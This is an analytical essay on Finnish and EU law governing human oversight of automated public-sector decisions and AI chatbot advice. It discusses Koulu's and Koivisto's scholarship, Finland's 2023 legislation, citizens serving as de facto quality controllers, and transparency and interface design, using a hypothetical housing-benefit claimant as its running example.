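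The EDPS's definition also gives little weight to the meeting between an official and the person affected. If an official listens to Leena, explains the rules and correctly refuses her claim, the decision is no better than the software's, so the conversation would not count as meaningful oversight. Koulu would say that the conversation still mattered. The EDPS's guidance does recommend appeals and ways for affected people to give feedback, but mainly as sources of information for improving the system.

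Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, come closer to Koulu's concern. They give three reasons for involving a human: to correct errors and bias, to have someone to hold accountable, and to bring empathy into the decision. In their example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps failing and learns that the student looks after younger siblings. The teacher can then extend deadlines or change the form of assessment. Koulu treats discretion and the encounter as separate, but here the teacher can use discretion well only because of the conversation. The same is true in Leena's case, where the loan does not appear as a loan in any database.

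They concluded that the Act only partly supports these aims. Among other gaps, it lacks rules on organisation-wide oversight and on how long oversight must last. They credited the Act with answering some objections to human oversight, in part by requiring staff to be AI-literate. The European Union has since weakened that requirement. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 still requires overseers to be trained.

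*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, points out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, although its causes also lie in the system's design and the setting in which people use it. The awareness duty is also hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but an inspector cannot easily establish whether a caseworker remained aware of it while busy, or whether awareness would have changed anything.

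The Commission could fill some of these gaps, since the amended Act provides for guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. It could state, for example, that an overseer without time to read the file lacks "necessary support".

### Koivisto's challenge

Koulu infers from the way the law works that humans matter to legal decisions. Courts and agencies use procedures built around people, so taking people out may remove something valuable. These procedures are good evidence that the law assumes a human decision-maker, but weaker evidence that the assumption is right.

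Ida Koivisto, a professor of public law at Helsinki and one of Koulu's co-authors on the handbook, disputes that assumption. Leiden University's *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026) summarises a lecture in which she argued that EU rules have created "new humans". Earlier law gave powers to civil servants and judges, who hold an office, whereas rules on oversight and intervention give tasks to a "human". This figure comes from discussions of technology, and its relation to any actual person is unclear. She calls the unexamined belief that such a person makes a process accountable or legitimate "naïve human exceptionalism". She proposes dropping the sharp distinction between humans and machines in public administration and treating software, human legal work and even lawyers' habits of thought as legal technologies.

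Koivisto had developed part of this with Sebastian Schwemer in a 2025 Verfassungsblog post, *A Warm Body in the Loop*. They wrote that Article 14 presumes overseers with almost superhuman capacities and that oversight may become "an empty shell", which is nearly Koulu's phrase. But they also warned that trust in humans can protect bad practices just because people carry them out, and can make lawmakers overlook improvements from well-designed automation. They asked what standard a human reviewer should meet, and whether error rates should be the benchmark. The post cites a text by Koulu and Koivisto on the human/machine dichotomy as forthcoming in 2025, so Koulu and Koivisto evidently share at least that part of the criticism.

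Koivisto's view extends Koulu's in one respect. Koulu had already concluded that automation should start from the purpose of a human task rather than copy the task. If that is right, lawyers should ask whether a person, a program or a combination of the two best serves each purpose.

On discretion, this could weaken Koulu's argument. She was describing software whose designers fix the criteria in advance. A current language model can read Leena's explanation, recognise the loan and recommend disregarding it, even though nobody wrote a rule for that case. Its makers and the agency still influence how it weighs such things, so some power does shift to them. But an agency can test whether the model uses discretion better than a caseworker who has one minute per file. Staff in Los Angeles let six defective requests through, which suggests that the human standard may be low.

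The encounter is harder to replace, because a lower error rate does not give a claimant the chance to explain herself to someone responsible for the decision. Koulu asks whether one can meaningfully encounter a machine, and leaves the question open. If one cannot, the law needs to give Leena a person to talk to, but Article 14 does not require the human overseer to meet her.

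## Automated decisions in Finland, transparency and the design of interfaces

Finnish law goes further than Article 14 in one respect. Since May 2023, a person who receives an unfavourable automated decision from a public authority has generally had the right to ask a human to reconsider it for free. But by then the Tax Administration and Kela, the agency that pays most of Finland's social benefits, had been automating decisions for years.

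### Automation first, legislation later

In 2018 and 2019, the Constitutional Law Committee of the Eduskunta, Finland's Parliament, called for legislation to protect people affected by automated decisions and keep officials accountable. Finnish officials are personally responsible for what they do in office, and when software rejects a claim, it is hard to tell which official is responsible. Parliament's Deputy Ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, who both monitor whether authorities obey the law, also found that automated procedures at the Tax Administration and Kela lacked the necessary legal basis.

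The Finnish Government responded with a bill that would also provide the national legal basis the GDPR requires for such decisions. Parliament passed it on 23 February 2023. The main amendment, Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), came into force on 1 May. Authorities that already used automation had 18 months to adapt, during which they could continue without offering the human review that the new law required.

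Under the amendment, an authority may automate a decision if nothing in the case calls for individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must also follow "processing rules", which *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp*, the text of the laws as passed by Eduskunta, defines as rules that a person has written in advance. This appears to exclude using a language model to assess the circumstances of a case.

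In Leena's housing benefit claim, for example, someone has to judge whether to disregard her brother's repayment, so the agency may not leave that question to software. A caseworker could settle it and let the software calculate the rest. But if the software's rules do not flag the claim for a caseworker, the software will decide a case that the law reserves for a human.

The legislation is stricter about who is responsible. An authority must name one person responsible for quality before the system goes into use and whenever it changes, and one responsible for monitoring and errors afterwards, though the same person could presumably do both. Whoever approves the documentation of the processing rules must check that the rules are lawful, including how they prevent discrimination and how the authority hears the people concerned. Public employees who do this work face the same criminal liability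 as officials, except that a court cannot remove them from office. For at least five years, the authority must be able to show which rules it used to decide a particular case and at which stages a human took part.

Koulu had argued that automation moves decisions from caseworkers to the people who design the system. The Finnish rules also shift some responsibility to those designers, but only for decisions that no human "checks and approves". As under Article 22 of the GDPR, an authority could therefore try to avoid these duties and a good deal of paperwork by having a person hurriedly approve each decision.

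To get a review, a person files a claim for rectification, which asks the authority to change its own decision. The Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003) sets a limit of 30 days. The claim must be in writing and explain what should change and why. The authority must handle it urgently and give reasons, and may not decide it automatically. A human with discretion would review Leena's claim, but she probably wouldn't get a meeting, because an authority has to hear someone orally only if this is necessary to investigate the matter and the person would have unreasonable difficulty responding in writing.

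An authority need not offer this review when it grants a person's request. The Finnish Government also proposed an exception that would let the Tax Administration automate its answers to some rectification claims.

Sweden relied on a single provision in its administrative procedure law, which since July 2018 has allowed one official, several officials together or an automated procedure to make a decision. The provision sets no test for which cases are suitable for automation. According to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, a 2023 article on Koulu's research, this approach soon proved too simple and needed fixing. Finland's longer rules are better as written, and Koulu and her Swedish partners set out to learn how well the authorities have adopted them in practice.

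### Citizens as quality controllers

Koulu and Terhi Esko, a postdoctoral researcher with a background in sociology, studied how the Finnish legislation came about. They read all the statements that organisations and others submitted during the drafting to see what opinions and visions of automation the respondents expressed and how they discussed citizens.

Esko and Koulu found that citizens were "conspicuously absent". Most statements took the authorities' point of view and dealt with good governance and the benefits of automation. Their writers did not really expect citizens to understand the technology, and treated them mainly as people about whom authorities make decisions. Esko and Koulu had the impression that the process served to keep existing systems running. The 18-month transition fits that impression, although stopping the systems at once would have delayed many people's benefits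 and tax decisions.

A study of statements can show whose concerns reached the drafters, but not how well the final law protects people. The law requires an authority to tell people when it has decided their case automatically, to publish its decision to start using the system, and to offer the free review. But most of these protections help only people who already suspect a mistake.

Esko and Koulu point out this second role. Citizens had little part in the drafting, yet authorities rely on them to find the system's faults by complaining. The same happens with websites, where an accessibility problem may go unnoticed unless a user reports it on a form. Esko asks how people can know when to complain if they do not understand how the authority reached its decision. People also tend to trust computers, so they may hesitate to challenge a tax decision made by an algorithm.

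Complaints are therefore a poor measure of quality. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 automated decisions wrongly cost people money, and that one in twenty of those affected notices and complains. The authority receives 50 justified complaints and may think that its error rate is 0.05%, when it is 1%. If the software gets more complicated and fewer people understand their decisions, complaints will fall further and the system will seem to have improved. People who receive too much money have even less reason to complain.

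The errors that remain hidden will probably affect some people more than others. Leena has a chance of spotting the mistake because she knows that her brother repaid a loan, but someone whose benefit depends on a formula with six inputs may not. Koulu also doubts that the problem will disappear as younger people grow up with computers, because dealing with an authority requires knowing how the authority works as well as how to use a website.

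The law partly addresses this problem. An authority must monitor the quality of its automated decisions whether or not anyone complains, and it can correct a wrong decision on its own initiative, generally within five years. The legislation does not specify how to monitor quality. Counting only rectification claims would repeat the mistake above, but an authority could find errors that no citizen had noticed by having experts decide a random sample of cases again.

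Hirvonen and Westerling, who have both worked on Koulu's research projects, take a similar view in *Beyond Human Oversight*. They compare the AI Act's proposed articles on human oversight and on quality management, the organised checking of a system throughout its development and use. For public administration, they recommend that legislators focus on mandatory quality management rather than rely heavily on human oversight.

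### Turning transparency into a technical requirement

Greater transparency seems an obvious remedy when people cannot recognise a wrong decision. Koulu's *Crafting Digital Transparency* (2021) treats transparency as a metaphor borrowed from architecture. People can see inside a system without being able to control it, just as they can look through a glass wall without being able to get in. Yet transparency suggests they have that control and makes the system's power seem more legitimate.

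Transparency has a narrower meaning in the GDPR, where it is mainly a person's right to clear information, in plain language, about how an organisation processes their data. The GDPR also requires "data protection by design", meaning that organisations must build the regulation's principles, including transparency, into their data processing from the planning stage. Koulu finds this somewhat circular, because transparency is the aim and transparent information is the means of achieving it.

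A legal value has to become something a developer can build and test. Koulu relies on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of the difficulties. Lawyers and engineers must agree on what the value means in a particular setting, decide what to do when it conflicts with other values, and check whether the finished product respects it.

Leena's agency might implement transparency by requiring every refusal to give a reason and the relevant section of the law in plain language. Leena would then read that her income exceeds the legal limit, but not that the software had counted the repayment or that the agency was free to disregard it. The purpose of informing her was to help her contest the decision, and she would be no better able to do so even though the developers had met their requirement.

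The agency could list every payment it counted, but a longer letter might confuse other claimants, and the extra development would cost money. Koulu argues that deciding whose needs come first is a political choice, and that it stops looking political once it becomes part of a technical specification. Developers, managers and suppliers make such choices without the public debate that legislation would get. She therefore distinguishes transparency *by* design, which concerns the finished system, from transparency *of* design, which would show who made the choices and which interests they considered.

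The Finnish legislation provides some of the second kind. An authority's published decision to start using a system must state the authority's reasons, the provisions it applied, the documents it relied on and who made the decision. The authority does not have to name the alternatives it rejected or any citizens it consulted. The decision also comes just before launch, when changes are expensive. Koulu follows the political theorist Langdon Winner in thinking that early choices matter most because they soon become hard to reverse.

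There is still a good case for building legal values into software. Unlike relying on citizens to complain, it works before anyone suffers harm and protects people who would never complain. Koulu's conclusion that transparency by design "does not exert meaningful control" therefore seems too sweeping. A rule that a person must be able to see every payment the agency counted would give Leena some control, even if officials had drafted it without asking her. Koulu's objection is more convincing for values such as fairness, where people disagree about what the software should achieve. She is also right that even good design leaves mistakes, so people still need a way to challenge them.

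*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports an experiment on automated decisions in child protection, in which both transparency and human discretion made the decisions seem more legitimate. The effects were larger among public administrators than among citizens, so administrators may overestimate how much these features reassure the public. The experiment measured perceived legitimacy, and an explanation can reassure people without helping them find a mistake.

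### Interfaces as legal phenomena

Koulu would make access a design goal alongside transparency. Her best example is a Finnish employment authority's web service for job seekers on benefits. The authority had optimised and tested the service only for laptops, but most job seekers used phones, on which they could not reach important content. Phone users failed to fill in required information, and the authority demanded money back from them. The Chancellor of Justice, applying the constitutional principle of good administration, criticised the authority for not considering how its users would reach the service.

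The fault was in the interface, the part of the system that users see, so a perfectly transparent algorithm would not have helped people with phones. Nobody had decided that they should have fewer rights. Existing law could deal with the fault, but only after people had received the demands.

This is why Koulu wants lawyers to study user interfaces as legal phenomena. People applying for student aid now usually deal with Kela through its website, so the order of the questions and the options in a menu affect whether they get what they are legally entitled to. In legal user interface research, a lawyer would ask what the designers assumed about users, what users must do to reach the authority, and whether the result complies with the law. The same questions apply to the caseworker's screen, which may or may not let a reviewer see Leena's attached letter.

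Koulu suggests making access measurable through usability tests. The EU's Web Accessibility Directive already does something similar by setting technical standards for people with disabilities, and it has applied to public-sector websites since September 2020. She admits that no indicator can fully measure access to justice, but thinks that even poor ones would make an authority reveal which users it had in mind. A good usability test checks whether people managed to do something, so her proposal need not conflict with her criticism that transparency rules turn into performance indicators. An agency could ask 50 claimants to find the mistake in a sample decision and count how many succeed, which would be more informative than a record that it had sent them an explanation.

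Three years later, Koulu (2024), in *In Search of Living Law*, looked for a way to help lawyers and designers understand each other. She noted that many of the AI Act's requirements are design requirements, and that designers may not know how to assess effects on fundamental rights. Hiring a lawyer does not solve this, because the lawyer and the designer then have to explain their fields to each other.

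She borrows the idea of "design patterns" from the architect Christopher Alexander. A pattern describes a recurring problem, its context and a solution that people can adapt. For example, Alexander observed that large public squares often feel deserted, partly because people cannot recognise faces or hear voices much beyond 25 or 30 metres, so he recommended squares only 15 to 25 metres across. Software engineers later used the same format for solutions in code. A legal pattern might address the problem that people who lose a benefit do not know what to dispute. The solution could be a page that lists each payment the agency counted as income, with a button beside each one to say "this was not income" and start a rectification claim.

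Design patterns would let small authorities reuse solutions that work elsewhere, but they are less help in deciding what counts as working. An agency and its claimants may disagree about whether a page that leads to more rectification claims is a success, whereas anyone can see whether a public square is lively or empty.

Koulu's project Digital Administration Redesigned for Everyone (DARE) was meant to lay the foundation for this research, using methods from law, social science and computer science. It aimed in part to find out how well the authorities' interfaces comply with the law. The study of the drafting statements came partly out of DARE, and it supports the project's premise that authorities design digital administration mostly from their own point of view. The employment service is a telling example of an interface that stops people from using their rights, but neither it nor the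 study shows how often this happens.

### AI in official advice

The government argues that automation makes decisions quicker and more consistent and will save money as the population ages. Its ambitions have grown, and Finland now plans to base public-sector operations on AI by 2031 and raise productivity by 20%, according to the Taiwanese news agency CNA's report *芬蘭公部門2031年前全面導入AI 70萬員工受衝擊* (2026). This would directly affect about 700,000 employees. Finér (2026), in *Raportti*, presents a report from the Kalevi Sorsa Foundation, a think tank, which instead concludes that AI and automated decisions are no shortcut to savings in public administration.

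The current dispute concerns advice rather than decisions. Since 2023, an authority has been allowed to use a chatbot to advise people only if it has checked the content of the advice beforehand. The authority must also tell users that they are talking to a machine, let them save the conversation and offer them contact with a human. The checking requirement rules out many AI systems, because nobody can read in advance every answer that a language model might write. Legislators intended this, because they had not settled which official would be responsible for an AI system's advice and wanted to see the EU's AI rules first.

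The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), a bill to change these rules, would allow such systems. An authority would have to ensure that the advice is lawful before introducing the system and monitor it afterwards. It would also have to assess the effects on people's legal protection and on discrimination. The government wants the change to take effect on 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible after that.

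While officials were still preparing the reform, Wong-Toropainen wrote in *The Role of EU data regulations in building trust in digital services* that she expected it to remove the duty to offer human contact. The bill instead requires authorities to ensure that people can also get advice from a human. How useful this is will depend on how long people have to wait. One argument for the reform is that technology could help maintain the present level of service despite staff cuts, but fewer staff will have less time to answer the phone.

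The bodies that would use the reform support it, as do some that supervise them. The Tax Administration, Verohallinto (2026), backed the draft in full because the duty to check advice in advance prevents it from using AI in its online customer service. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, Eduskunnan oikeusasiamies (2026), considered legislation of this kind necessary in principle. Koulu's lab, the University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab, commented on the AI Act, profiling, legal protection and the quality of advice in its *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6a §:n muuttamisesta* (2026).

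The drafting resembled the process that Esko and Koulu had criticised. Ministries, Kela, the Tax Administration, local and regional government and their associations sat on the working group, but no organisation representing the people who use the advice did. The public could comment once there was a draft, by attending a hearing or sending in statements. Koulu has complained that Finland lacks a debate about the limits of digitalisation and asked, "What if we didn't digitalise everything?" In the case of advice, however, a good chatbot could help someone at midnight, when no other help is available.

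Wrong advice is also harder to detect than a wrong decision. If a chatbot tells Leena that her income is too high and she never applies, she has no decision to contest. If she learned that the advice was wrong, she could file an administrative complaint, but the supervising authority can only issue guidance or a warning, not grant her the benefit. The agency would have to find such mistakes itself, for example by testing the chatbot on cases like hers and having experts check the answers.
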